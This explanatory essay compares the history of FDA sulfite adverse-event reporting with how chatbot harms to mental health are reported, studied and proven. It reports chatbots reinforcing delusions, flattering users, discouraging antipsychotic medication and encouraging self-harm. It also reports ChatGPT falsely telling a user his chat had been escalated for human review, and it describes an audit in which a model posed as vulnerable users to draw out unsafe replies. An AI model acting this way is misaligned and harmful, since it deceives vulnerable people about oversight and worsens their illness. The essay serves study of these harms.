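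Congress tightened drug law after disasters. More than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine sold without any safety testing, and a 1938 law then required manufacturers to show that their drugs were safe. Amendments in 1962 also required them to report adverse reactions. The company that holds a drug's approval is the obvious party to make responsible for reporting. Nobody held an approval for sulfites, because substances "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) didn't need one, and the powder's manufacturer, a food processor and a restaurant could all have affected the dose.

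The same gap lasted longer for dietary supplements. According to Food Safety Magazine, FDA relied on voluntary reports about supplements until Congress acted in December 2006, after consumer groups and some members of Congress had complained that the agency was learning too little about serious harms.

But a legal duty doesn't guarantee a working system. In 1974, GAO found that some of FDA's own medical officers didn't know the agency's system for drug reactions existed, and that staff weren't adequately following up incomplete reports.

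### Why the published sulfite counts differ

Sources give different totals for how many people sulfites harmed. *Sensitivity to food additives, vaso-active amines and salicylates* gives one of the earliest, more than 250 reports and six deaths by 1984. In 1986, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Labeling Order Is Effective Next June* repeated the figure then in circulation, 13 deaths.

| Period the count covers | Complaints | Deaths | Source |
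|---|---|---|---|
| To 1984 | More than 250 | 6 | *Sensitivity to food additives, vaso-active amines and salicylates* |
| Before the August 1985 proposal | At least 500 | 13 | Los Angeles Times |
| To mid-September 1985 | About 850 | 20 | Lecos |
| To March 1990 | Nearly 1,000 | 4, from potatoes alone | Los Angeles Times |
| "Over a 10-year period" | 1,097 | Not given | Papazian |
| 1980 to June 1999 | 1,132 | Not given | Food Safety Magazine |

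Much of the difference between the counts of 500 and 850 reports comes from their dates. The 500 reports prompted FDA to study sulfites before it proposed in August 1985 to ban their use on raw produce. The 850 include all reports received by mid-September.

The death counts are harder to reconcile. Lecos counted 20 reported deaths in 1985, but a year later the newspaper gave 13 deaths linked to sulfites since 1982. The most likely explanation is that 20 deaths had been alleged and officials accepted a connection in 13 of them. Campaigners spoke of "confirmed" deaths. Mitch Zeller, a lawyer for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, told the Los Angeles Times that raw produce had caused only half of those, so the choice of which deaths to count affected the argument over how far the ban should go.

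Papazian's total of 1,097 is the most misleading. She wrote that the monitoring system had tracked sulfite reactions since 1985, which suggests 1,097 complaints after that date, on top of most of the 850 that FDA already had. But FDA received only 34 reports from 1996 to mid-1999, according to *Sulfites—A Food and Drug Administration Review of Recalls and Reported Adverse Events*. Subtracting these from the 1999 total of 1,132 leaves 1,098, one more than Papazian's figure, so hers very probably includes reports going back to 1980. The newspaper's "nearly 1,000" complaints "since 1985" probably does too.

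The same FDA review gives an average of 111 reports a year for 1980 to 1987, or about 890 in all, only 40 more than the agency had in September 1985. Either complaints almost stopped during two years of heavy publicity, or FDA later removed some from its count, perhaps as duplicates.

### What a count can show

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = people exposed × share of them harmed × share of harmed people who report it

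A regulator usually knows only the number of reports. If 10 million people use a product and 100 report a harm, the product may have harmed 1,000 people, one in ten of whom reported it, or 100,000 people, one in a thousand of whom did. The risk would be one in 10,000 in the first case and one in 100 in the second.

FDA received 111 sulfite reports a year. That is one report for about every 4,500 sensitive people if 500,000 Americans were sensitive, or one for about every 22,000 if one in a hundred Americans was. Many of those who didn't report will have had no reaction that year. But people who mistook a reaction for ordinary asthma, or who didn't know FDA was collecting reports, had no reason to write to the agency.

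Publicity can raise the number of reports even if the harm hasn't changed. FDA received 108 complaints about aspartame in the first half of 1983 and 248 in the second half, and its staff suspected that media attention contributed to the rise. But the agency had approved aspartame for fizzy drinks that July, so more people were consuming it. Sulfite complaints rose from more than 250 to about 850 while FDA's outside scientists declared the preservatives a hazard to some people and the agency proposed its ban. Some of the new complaints may have described earlier reactions that people had only now linked to sulfites.

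Raw totals are also a poor guide to which product is more dangerous. By January 1987, FDA had received about 3,100 complaints about aspartame, several times as many as about sulfites. The CDC found no evidence that aspartame was causing serious, widespread harm, but said that some people might have an "as yet undefined sensitivity". *An analysis of FDA passive surveillance reports of seizures* (Tollefson and Barnard, 1992) examined 251 reports of seizures after people consumed aspartame. In most cases, the medical records, the timing, the amounts consumed and the results of challenge tests did not support a link. FDA gives a similar warning about its current database, the Human Foods Complaint System (HFCS), which includes complaints about taste and packaging as well as illness.

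Reports are most useful for helping investigators decide whom to interview and what to test. The heavily sulfited salsa was discovered because one doctor noticed that six emergency patients had all eaten the same brand.

Regulators can also get the missing denominator by requiring companies to report how much their products are used. Aspartame's manufacturer had to supply data on consumption as a condition of approval. It paid a market research firm to survey 2,000 households a year, which recorded what every member ate over two weeks. GAO notes that the firm reported separately on heavy consumers, people with diabetes, dieters and women of childbearing age. A chatbot developer can get much of this information from its own logs, but has no similar duty to share it with anyone.

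### Where people report harm from AI

The feedback button is the most immediate way to report harm. A thumbs-down shows the developer that a user disliked an answer, but not that anyone was hurt. A parent or psychiatrist who sees the harm weeks later usually has no access to the account, so they can't use the button to report it.

The computer scientist Ehud Reiter writes in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* (2026) that vendors treat the feedback users do send them as commercially sensitive. Reports to support desks also stay inside the company. Anyone who wants to make a harm known outside the company must find one of several voluntary collections of reports.

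The Human Line Project publishes accounts of chatbot harm that people send in or that have appeared in the media. Reiter finds the stories moving but doesn't know how representative they are. The AI Incident Database covers harm from all kinds of AI, and Reiter describes it as much larger and less carefully edited. Most people have heard of neither, so whether a case is recorded depends partly on whether the victim or a relative happens to find one of them.

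The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that builds its entries from news articles, so counting the entries measures press coverage better than it measures injuries. One entry, *AI Chatbots Facilitate Violence and Harm, Raise Mental Health and Safety Concerns*, combines several investigations, some into chatbots that helped users plan attacks and others into bad advice to vulnerable patients. An AI system wrote the summary and the reason for calling it an incident, but the reason covers only medical advice. The entry records the industry and the type of harm but has no heading for the model version or how long anyone had used it.

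Published totals for chatbot harm vary as much as those for sulfites. In October 2025 Fortune cited an estimate of at least 17 reported cases of people falling into delusions after long conversations with chatbots. Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted nearly 50 mental health crises. The same person may appear in more than one collection, so adding the totals could count some people twice.

Researchers can search health records for harm instead of waiting for someone to report it, an approach called active surveillance. Reiter describes a Danish study in which Olsen and colleagues searched psychiatric notes from a population of 1.5 million for mentions of chatbots between September 2022 and June 2025. They identified 38 cases of harm, such as chatbots reinforcing delusions or mania, in less than 0.1 percent of the service's patients. The total is probably too low, because a note mentions a chatbot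 only if the patient brings it up or the doctor asks. It also excludes anyone who never saw a psychiatrist.

### How Allan Brooks tried to report his case

Brooks tried to tell OpenAI what had happened to him, through ChatGPT and through the company's support staff. He had no history of mental illness and had spent about 300 hours in the conversation before another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him break free of his delusion.

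ChatGPT falsely promised to escalate the conversation and also told the user that the chat was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, but he told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the claims were convincing enough to make him ask the company whether ChatGPT had gained the ability to escalate chats. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

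A false confirmation can do more damage than no reporting button, because people who believe their report went through may stop trying. Brooks, however, wrote to OpenAI's support staff repeatedly, describing the psychological harm and enclosing excerpts. According to Adler, most replies were generic or irrelevant, and included advice on personalisation settings. Support staff did not pass the case to the safety team.

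OpenAI's safety tools could also detect the excessive agreement, but Adler told Nolan that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". The company could therefore have learned of the case from the conversation, from Brooks's letters or from its own software.

OpenAI replied that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT. It said it had since improved how the model responds to people in distress, including by referring them to professional help and encouraging them to take breaks. None of these changes would get a complaint to someone able to investigate it. Adler proposed, among other things, staffing support teams properly. A developer could also connect the chatbot to a real reporting function that returns a reference number, and train it to tell users when it cannot send a report.

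### Reports about medical devices and mental health software

Medical AI already has official reporting channels. In the United States, manufacturers, importers and the facilities that use medical devices must report certain adverse events to the FDA, while patients and doctors can choose to. Cohen (2025) and his co-authors made the first systematic assessment of how well this system works for AI, using reports linked to about 950 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2010 to 2023. They concluded that the system is insufficient for assessing the devices' safety and effectiveness.

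Some harmful errors probably go unreported because nobody recognises them. A program that overlooks a tumour still produces an ordinary-looking scan report, whereas a pump that stops has obviously malfunctioned. If the patient later falls ill, the doctor may assume that the tumour was hard to see. A single case also can't show that the program misses tumours more often in one group of patients.

Mental health software has a similar problem even in trials, where researchers are supposed to monitor for harm. *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)*, published in August 2025 by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), cites a review of trials of digital mental health products in which only 26 percent reported adverse events in their main publication. Those trials were inconsistent in reporting how serious the events were,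 whether they were expected, and whether the product had caused them. A published trial that mentions no harm is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

Close supervision can catch mistakes that patients might never report because they might not notice them. In a 2026 trial that Reiter describes, 100 real patients talked to a Google medical chatbot before an appointment while physicians monitored the sessions. The physicians never had to stop a session, but in three cases they corrected a minor error or gave the patient extra safety information.

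The MHRA responded to the wider problem by giving manufacturers examples of what to report. It worked with clinicians, researchers and people who had experienced mental illness to add cases such as a faulty AI assessment that leads to a wrong diagnosis. It also warned that therapy chatbots might enable suicidal thoughts or delusions. The examples matter because a software company may not think of a patient's worsening delusion as a product fault. But the duty to report covers only software that counts as a medical device, so it normally does not apply when someone has the same conversation with a general-purpose chatbot.

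### The Stanford proposal

Gailmard and colleagues at Stanford University propose a government system for reporting adverse events involving all kinds of AI. They reviewed 21 studies of existing US reporting systems and compared the design of 11 systems in fields including drugs, vaccines, aviation, vehicles and computer security. They write that any such system has to specify which events people report, what information they give, who reports and how quickly, who receives the information, and what penalties or protections apply.

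The main AI developers would have to report, because they know most about how their systems behave and fail. Companies that build on their models could report voluntarily, as could ordinary users. At first, mandatory reporting would cover only a narrow set of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches, and reporting less serious harms would be voluntary. A central office would receive the reports and pass them to the agency responsible for the subject. For example, a report about a faulty AI medical device would go to the Food and Drug Administration, and one about a deceptive product would go to the Federal Trade Commission.

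The authors anticipate several objections:

- **Companies will hide their failures.** They propose a safe harbour, which would protect a company from punitive enforcement if it reported promptly and openly and had not been wilfully negligent. US aviation already works partly in this way, since people who report to its voluntary safety system receive some immunity from penalties such as suspension of a flying certificate.
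- **Trivial reports will swamp the agency.** Starting with a few well-defined events would keep the number manageable, and officials could widen the definition as they gained experience.
- **The rules will go out of date.** Legislators could require periodic reviews or give the rules an expiry date.
- **The government lacks money and expertise.** The federal AI Safety Institute had a budget of only $10 million in 2024. The authors would extend existing systems instead of building everything anew, and bring in universities. They point to RADAR, a partnership begun in 1998, which found reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials and passive surveillance had missed.

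These answers are fairly persuasive for a sudden failure with an obvious cause, but less so for harm to a small, vulnerable group. The narrow list would need to include deaths and hospital admissions after psychiatric crises, or developers could lawfully ignore cases like those that Hill and Valentino-DeVries found. Sending reports to existing agencies also works only if one of them has jurisdiction. The FDA may have no authority over a general-purpose chatbot that contributes to a user's psychosis, and the Federal Trade Commission is not a medical agency.

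The safe harbour's protection from a regulator's fines may encourage honest reports, but a company could still fear that an injured user's lawyers would obtain them and use them in a lawsuit. If the law also blocked those lawsuits, the data would be better, but injured people could not sue for compensation.

Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that reports cannot show how large a risk is without figures on how often people use an AI system and for what. A duty to submit usage figures, like the one attached to aspartame, would fill this gap. Gailmard and colleagues also acknowledge that reporting depends on people recognising a reportable event. The affected person may be the last to notice that anything is wrong, so doctors and relatives need a way to report too.

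### What an AI report needs to record

FDA investigators asked about the person, their symptoms, and what they had consumed and when. A report of harm from an AI system needs all of this, plus details that had no equivalent, or only a rough one, in food reports.

| Field | Rough counterpart in a food report | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, date and time | Brand and batch | The developer may since have changed the model under the same name |
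| App and its standing instructions | Restaurant and recipe | Another company may have altered how the model behaves |
| Settings, including any chosen personality | None | Two users of one version may receive different replies |
| Memory, and what it contained | None | Earlier conversations may have shaped the harmful one |
| Length of the conversation and hours of use per day | Amount eaten | Safeguards can weaken in long conversations |
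| Transcript | Leftover food for the laboratory | The person may misremember what the system wrote |
| Warnings shown and internal flags raised | Label | Investigators can see whether safeguards failed to detect the danger or nobody acted on them |

Most users could not fill in this form, because they rarely know which version of the system they used, and someone in a crisis cannot be expected to list their settings. The developer's logs contain much of this information, so a report could come in two parts. The user, a relative or a doctor would describe what happened to the person, and the developer would attach the technical record under the same reference number.

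The transcript requires more care, since it may contain very private writing. The user should decide how much of it to share, if any, and a relative's report should not automatically give access to the account. Investigators could still look for similar cases without the transcript by using the model version, the settings and the hours of use. The developer would also need to keep a working copy of that version so that investigators can test it.

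## Establishing that the system caused the harm, and who is sensitive

Even a complete report, with a transcript and the model version, shows only that someone was harmed after using a product. To find out whether the product caused the harm, investigators have to work out what would have happened if the person hadn't used it. Allergists could do this for sulfites by giving patients a measured dose and watching them. Nobody can ethically run a similar test of a chatbot on people prone to psychosis, so the evidence about chatbots is less direct.

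### How doctors confirmed that sulfites cause reactions

*Sensitivity to food additives, vaso-active amines and salicylates* dates the first description of sensitivity to sulfites in food to 1973, when a doctor named Kochen described a young child who had repeated asthma attacks after eating dried fruit from sealed bags. According to a review by Bush (1986), nobody tested the child with sulfites, so something else in the fruit could have been responsible.

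Doctors can settle such a question with a challenge test, giving a person who may be sensitive a controlled dose under supervision and watching for a reaction. In *Sensitivity to ingested metabisulfites in asthmatic subjects* (1981), Stevenson and Simon tested four people with asthma who had suddenly begun to wheeze severely while eating out. The patients swallowed sulfite and placebo capsules without knowing which was which, and reacted 15 to 30 minutes after taking the sulfite. Bush adds that their FEV1, the volume of air a person can blow out in one second, fell by 23 to 49 percent.

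The placebo matters because frightened or unstable patients can react even when given no sulfites. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health tested 33 patients, most of whom had suffered unexplained anaphylaxis, a sudden and severe allergic-type reaction. The two who reacted to sulfites also reacted to the placebo. Another team tested 12 patients with unexplained anaphylaxis, nine of whom had fallen ill after restaurant meals, and none reacted to doses totalling 391 milligrams. Much smaller amounts could trigger reactions in people with asthma. One patient in Bush's review began wheezing ten minutes after swallowing 5 milligrams, and the patient's FEV1 fell by 52 percent.

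### How many people with asthma were sensitive

These early tests involved people who already suspected sulfites, so they could not show how common the sensitivity was. *Prevalence of sensitivity to sulfiting agents in asthmatic patients* (Bush et al., 1986) reports a study that gave sulfite capsules to 203 people with asthma, including 83 who depended on steroid drugs to control it. The researchers counted a reaction when FEV1 fell by more than 20 percent within 30 minutes. In this first round, the researchers knew what each capsule contained but the patients did not. Twelve of the 21 people who reacted then repeated the test double-blind.

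| Patients | Tested | Reacted at first | Retested | Reacted again | Estimated share sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent on steroids | 83 | 16 | 7 | 3 | About 8% |
| Not dependent on steroids | 120 | 5 | 5 | 1 | About 0.8% |
| All | 203 | 21 | 12 | 4 | 3.9% |

Only a third of the retested patients reacted again. The published estimate of 3.9 percent follows if the people who skipped the second test would have reacted at the same rate as those who took it:

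(16 × 3/7 + 5 × 1/5) ÷ 203 ≈ 7.9 ÷ 203 ≈ 3.9%

The first round alone would have given 10 percent. But the correction depends on very few people, and one confirmed reaction out of five is compatible with a true rate from below 1 percent to about 72 percent.

The estimated prevalence also depends on the mix of patients. People dependent on steroids made up 41 percent of the sample, a far larger share than among people with asthma generally. If their share were 10 percent, the same calculation would give a prevalence of about 1.6 percent. The researchers therefore concluded that the prevalence among all people with asthma was below 3.9 percent, less than the 5 percent FDA was still quoting ten years later.

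Other estimates were higher. *Sulfite hypersensitivity. A critical review* cites studies that put the figure at 5 to 10 percent of people with chronic asthma, and *Adverse reactions to the sulphite additives* reports that most studies found 3 to 10 percent. The estimates varied with the severity of the patients' asthma and the strictness of the blinding, and the form of the dose also made a large difference. In one study that Bush describes, 19 of 29 children with steroid-dependent asthma reacted to sulfite in an acidic drink, but none reacted to it in a capsule.

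The likely reason is that acid turns some of the sulfite into sulfur dioxide gas, which the children inhaled as they drank. Another team found that sensitive patients did not react when sulfite went into the stomach through a tube, but did react when they used it as a mouthwash and spat it out. They could also swallow the acidic drink safely if they held their breath. A capsule test could therefore wrongly clear someone who would be in danger from a glass of wine.

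Suspicion alone is a poor guide to who is sensitive. *Sulfite hypersensitivity* describes a food allergy clinic where 27 people with suspected sulfite sensitivity completed a challenge test and only two reacted. In *Diagnosis of sulfite and aspirin sensitivity*, Bush, Zoratti and Taylor (1990) considered a properly conducted challenge the only way to make the diagnosis.

### What doctors ask about a single case

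When doctors cannot run a challenge test, they usually ask whether the harm followed the exposure at a plausible interval, whether the person improved when the exposure stopped, whether the problem returned when the exposure resumed, and whether something else could explain what happened. A return of symptoms is especially informative because the symptoms would have to follow the exposure by coincidence twice.

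*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a case in enough detail to try this. A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department after a week of strange behaviour. It had begun after an event where he took about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He had slept about five hours in six nights and believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected. He had also been talking intensely to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. One of its messages read, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed."

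The timing counts against the chatbot as the original cause. The conversation the patient gave his psychiatrists began after he had taken the drugs and continued until he was waiting to be detained in hospital. The chatbot could still have made a developing illness worse, and he may have had earlier conversations that the psychiatrists did not see.

The patient improved after the hospital restricted his access to chatbots, but he had also stopped taking recreational drugs, started the antipsychotic olanzapine and begun to sleep. Any of these could explain the improvement. He was mildly manic again when he later entered a private clinic, although his care plan at home had still restricted chatbots. He then stopped taking olanzapine and recovered anyway. This suggests that much of the illness ran its course whether or not he was talking to ChatGPT.

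Nobody tested whether his symptoms would return if he went back to heavy chatbot use. Shah and Morrin considered the drugs the more likely cause. He was also dealing with gambling debts, stress at work and the death of a parent. Only long-term follow-up could show whether he had bipolar disorder.

There is better evidence that the chatbot affected his treatment. ChatGPT discouraged him from taking olanzapine, and he cited a chatbot's advice when he refused it in the emergency department. However, he refused the drug again at the private clinic, when doctors judged him able to make the decision, so he might have refused it the first time without any encouragement.

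Two other published cases leave similar doubts. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old patient who was already psychotic when his evening conversations with a chatbot he called "Noah" came to light. The chatbot had agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. He improved over about three months, but during that time his doctors both switched him to long-acting injections, which he could not skip day by day, and helped him use the chatbot less.

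*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chat log began three months before she came to hospital. The chatbot's replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers. The order of events fits a causal role for the chatbot better than in Shah and Morrin's case, but she also arrived with a fever, confusion and a week of total insomnia, which all point to possible physical causes.

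Asking whether someone improves without the chatbot can also mislead. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* warns that people may grieve, or show something like withdrawal, when they suddenly lose an AI system they depend on. A patient may therefore get worse for a while after giving up a chatbot that was harming them. After a suicide, investigators can't observe the effect of stopping or resuming use, and have only the timing, the transcript and whatever else was happening in the person's life.

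### Why a challenge test would be unethical

Bush, Zoratti and Taylor warned that sulfite challenges could cause life-threatening reactions, but doctors could start with a few milligrams, measure the patient's breathing and treat an attack as soon as it began. Chatbot harm develops more slowly. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a minority of users drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks.

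A researcher who deliberately induced psychosis would have no reliable way to reverse it. The volunteer might also stop believing that anything was wrong, and so become unable to use the right to withdraw. No safeguard could justify trying to make someone suicidal. Blinding would also be difficult, because participants can read the chatbot's replies. Researchers have therefore turned to substitutes for such experiments.

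### Simulated users

A second AI model can stand in for the vulnerable person. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested nine chatbots this way in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, published in August. Psychiatrists wrote profiles for five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment. They combined each with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a distorted belief or help with a risky plan, for 30 profiles in all. Running each profile three times with every chatbot produced 810 conversations.

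Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user, with instructions to draw out unsafe replies while staying in character. A conversation ended when Claude judged that the chatbot had failed, or after ten exchanges. Another model then scored how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

Among the simulated vulnerable users, those with psychosis or mania received the most concerning replies and those with obsessive-compulsive disorder the least. Simulated healthy users who made the same six kinds of request received less concerning replies than the vulnerable users did. Scores, where lower is better, generally rose as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), and Grok 4 had the worst. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, except for Grok.

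Claude's score may be biased, because Claude models also played the user and judged the replies. When the researchers used GPT-5 for both roles, Claude's score rose to 1.9 but was still the lowest. They also asked 27 clinicians to rate samples of the conversations. The clinicians' ratings correlated with the automated judge's at 0.49 and with one another's at 0.41. The judge therefore agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another, though neither level of agreement was especially high.

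The researchers could also go back and change one message, which is impossible with real patients. They replaced the chatbot's first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning than in an unaltered copy, and some difference remained over five further exchanges. Rewriting the user's message also made the chatbot's next reply safer. These experiments are good evidence that each side of the conversation affects what the chatbot writes next.

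The audit's results are not evidence that the replies make anyone ill, because the user was simulated. The audit also tested the models without the memory and safety features of the apps people use, and ten exchanges are far fewer than a person would have over weeks of conversation. *DelusionEval* (2026) therefore argues for testing chatbots on long conversations that resemble those of vulnerable users.

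### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Researchers can ethically randomise real people if they expect only mild effects. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint MIT and OpenAI study that randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups. The researchers asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each group used one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) for one of three kinds of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice).

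Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences). Heavier users did worse on all four, even after the analysis adjusted for their initial scores.

But participants chose how long to talk, so people whose lives were getting worse that month may have spent more time with ChatGPT, which would produce the same pattern. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely and socialised less. Since everyone used a chatbot, the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the season, caused these changes.

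Comparisons between the nine groups should be more reliable, because participants did not choose their group. After adjusting for time spent, the researchers found that people using either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people using text, though these advantages disappeared among heavier users. But the assigned version also affected how long people talked, which averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Someone who types for six minutes may differ from someone who speaks with the engaging voice for six minutes, so adjusting for time partly undoes the randomisation.

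Exposure was also much lower than in the worst reported cases. The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.32 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day. Allan Brooks's 300 hours were about 120 times the average participant's total. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the effects of such heavy use, and four weeks may be too short for slower effects to appear.

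In exploratory analyses, people who formed strong attachments to others, or who avoided their own emotions, were more likely to end up lonely. Those who had used companion chatbots before were more likely to become dependent on ChatGPT. The researchers treated these results as leads for further study because they had not assigned participants' personality traits or past chatbot use.

### Health records

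Patient records cover the severe illnesses that trials must avoid. Danish researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 cases of harm in psychiatric notes, according to Fortune (2026). Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, reports that the harms included delusions, worsening eating disorders and encouragement of self-harm. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, and he regards the findings as support for that idea.

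Bergson, Vassall and colleagues published a larger American study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, in October 2026. They searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, looking for words related to AI in notes from December 2022 to April 2026. From the matches, they kept patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder and read their notes. In 28 patients, 0.013 percent of the 215,712, they judged that using a chatbot had made psychosis worse. Another 17 patients had used AI harmlessly, for example to look up recipes, and 28 others had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

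Of the 28 patients whose psychosis a chatbot had apparently worsened, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 users who were not harmed. This may be because people are particularly vulnerable in early psychosis, or because doctors ask more questions, including about chatbots, when someone first arrives with psychosis. Most of the 28 were not new to mental illness, as 24 had already received outpatient treatment.

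The researchers also sorted the 28 cases by the role the chatbot seemed to play. It had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had apparently set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3. In 6 others, the chatbot had become the subject of the delusion, and one case fitted no category. This is the strongest clinical evidence that chatbots mostly worsen existing illness, but the researchers had to infer each role from a doctor's notes.

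Bergson and colleagues consider their figure of 0.013 percent consistent with OpenAI's estimates of distress among its users. The figures are hard to compare because theirs counts patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's count users in a single week.

### What happens when a model changes

If a developer changes a model for everyone on the same day, researchers can compare harm before and after. Such natural experiments avoid the problem of people choosing their own exposure, but the comparison is only reliable if nothing else changes at the same time.

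The closest published comparison is also in the Vanderbilt study. Doctors recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, in May 2024. If they had recorded cases at a constant rate, about 16 would have come after the release. However, far more people were using chatbots by then, and news stories about "AI psychosis" may have prompted doctors to ask patients about chatbot use. The notes also named ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish cause.

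A better study would include people whose chatbot did not change. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, researchers could in principle have compared the change in psychiatric crises among ChatGPT users with the change among users of rival chatbots over the same months. They would have needed to know which product each patient used, and to account for distress among users who missed the old model.

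### Chat logs, news reports and reviews

Logs show what a chatbot wrote and in what order, which medical notes rarely do. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) draws on usable logs from 19 people who believed that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Dupré's *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (2026) reports that the chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs.

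The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions, so these conversations cannot be used to estimate how often chatbots cause delusions. To learn whether reinforcement leads to illness, they would also need logs from people who received similar replies and stayed well.

Evidence about suicide is thinner and comes largely from the media. Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* describes a study of 71 news articles covering 36 mental health crises. The coverage concentrated on severe outcomes, especially the suicides of young people. Chung et al. (2026) concluded that media reports could not establish cause. Newspapers have little reason to cover a suicidal person whom a chatbot persuaded to call a helpline, so their stories cannot show whether chatbots prevent more deaths than they contribute to.

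Surveys reach people who never appear in the news. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, in which 14.7 percent said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. If even a fraction of these accounts are accurate, such encouragement is common. But the figure is based on what adolescents remember reading and doesn't measure how many went on to hurt themselves.

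In October 2026, Dupré (2026) reported in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* on a review of severe outcomes by researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London. The researchers linked emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worsening mental illness, harmful advice and suicidal acts, but also noted possible benefits such as short-term relief from loneliness. Dupré's headline makes the stronger claim that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm. Because the review draws on existing research, it has the same difficulty telling causes from coincidences.

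### Is heavy use a cause or a sign?

People who are lonely, anxious or becoming ill may turn to chatbots more. Heavy use would then be associated with distress even if chatbots did no harm. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on its users' mental health, 1 percent of them are in distress, and 30 percent of those become heavy users, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. About 2.9 percent of heavy users would be in distress, against 0.8 percent of light users, almost a fourfold difference.

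Some evidence supports this explanation. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a large longitudinal study in which depression and anxiety predicted adolescents' later dependence on AI, partly because the adolescents wanted company or escape. Other findings fit it less well. In *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal*, lonely people did not use chatbots more often than others, though they found chatbots easier to deal with than people. ICT&Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* describes a study in which heavy use was not in itself associated with worse well-being, which depended more on why people used the chatbot.

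Sceptics can also point to the lack of direct proof. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review from August 2026, reports of AI-associated psychosis can suggest how chatbots might do harm but cannot establish that they cause or worsen psychosis. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* similarly says that researchers have documented dependence and social withdrawal in some groups but have not yet measured them as effects on the whole population.

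Those who blame chatbots reply that an existing illness does not rule out another cause. *Technological folie à deux* attributes the danger to the interaction between a person's vulnerabilities and chatbot behaviors such as flattery and role-play. In the sulfite tests, the patients who wheezed after a capsule already had asthma, but the capsule still caused the attack. Similarly, a chatbot that turns a mild manic episode into a hospital admission has caused harm, even if the person would have been manic anyway.

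That reply is right about what counts as a cause, but it doesn't show that the chatbot made the difference. Comparison with a placebo showed this for sulfites. To show it for chatbots, researchers would need to find that otherwise similar people did worse because of what the system wrote or how long they used it.

One way to investigate whether the system caused the harm is to follow vulnerable people week by week, with their consent, and link their chat logs to their medical records. If symptoms usually worsen before use rises, heavy use is probably a sign of worsening illness rather than its cause. If use or flattering replies usually increase first, the evidence that they contribute to the harm is stronger, although a person in the earliest stage of psychosis may change their habits before anyone notices symptoms.

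The A/B tests that developers already run could provide stronger evidence, because they assign users to model versions at random. If chatbot use is only a sign of distress, crises should be equally common with a flattering version and a more candid one, and any difference would have to come from the model. If 0.07 percent of users normally show signs of psychosis or mania, a developer would need about 600,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of one-fifth. That is a small fraction of ChatGPT's users. The developer would also need to confirm a sample of cases with evidence from outside the chat, since a different model may change how people write without changing how they feel.

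It would be wrong to expose people to a version that the developer already believes is dangerous. But researchers could randomly offer some vulnerable heavy users a more cautious model or help using the chatbot less, while the rest continued as before. If the first group then had fewer crises, the chatbot or the time spent on it was part of the cause, whatever had led those people to use it.

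## Setting exposure thresholds

After investigators establish that a product harms some people, regulators have to set an exposure threshold, the amount of exposure that triggers a duty or a limit. The threshold can be the smallest amount a laboratory can measure, the amount most people tolerate, or the amount sensitive people tolerate. For sulfites, these three thresholds differed widely.

### Three limits for sulfites

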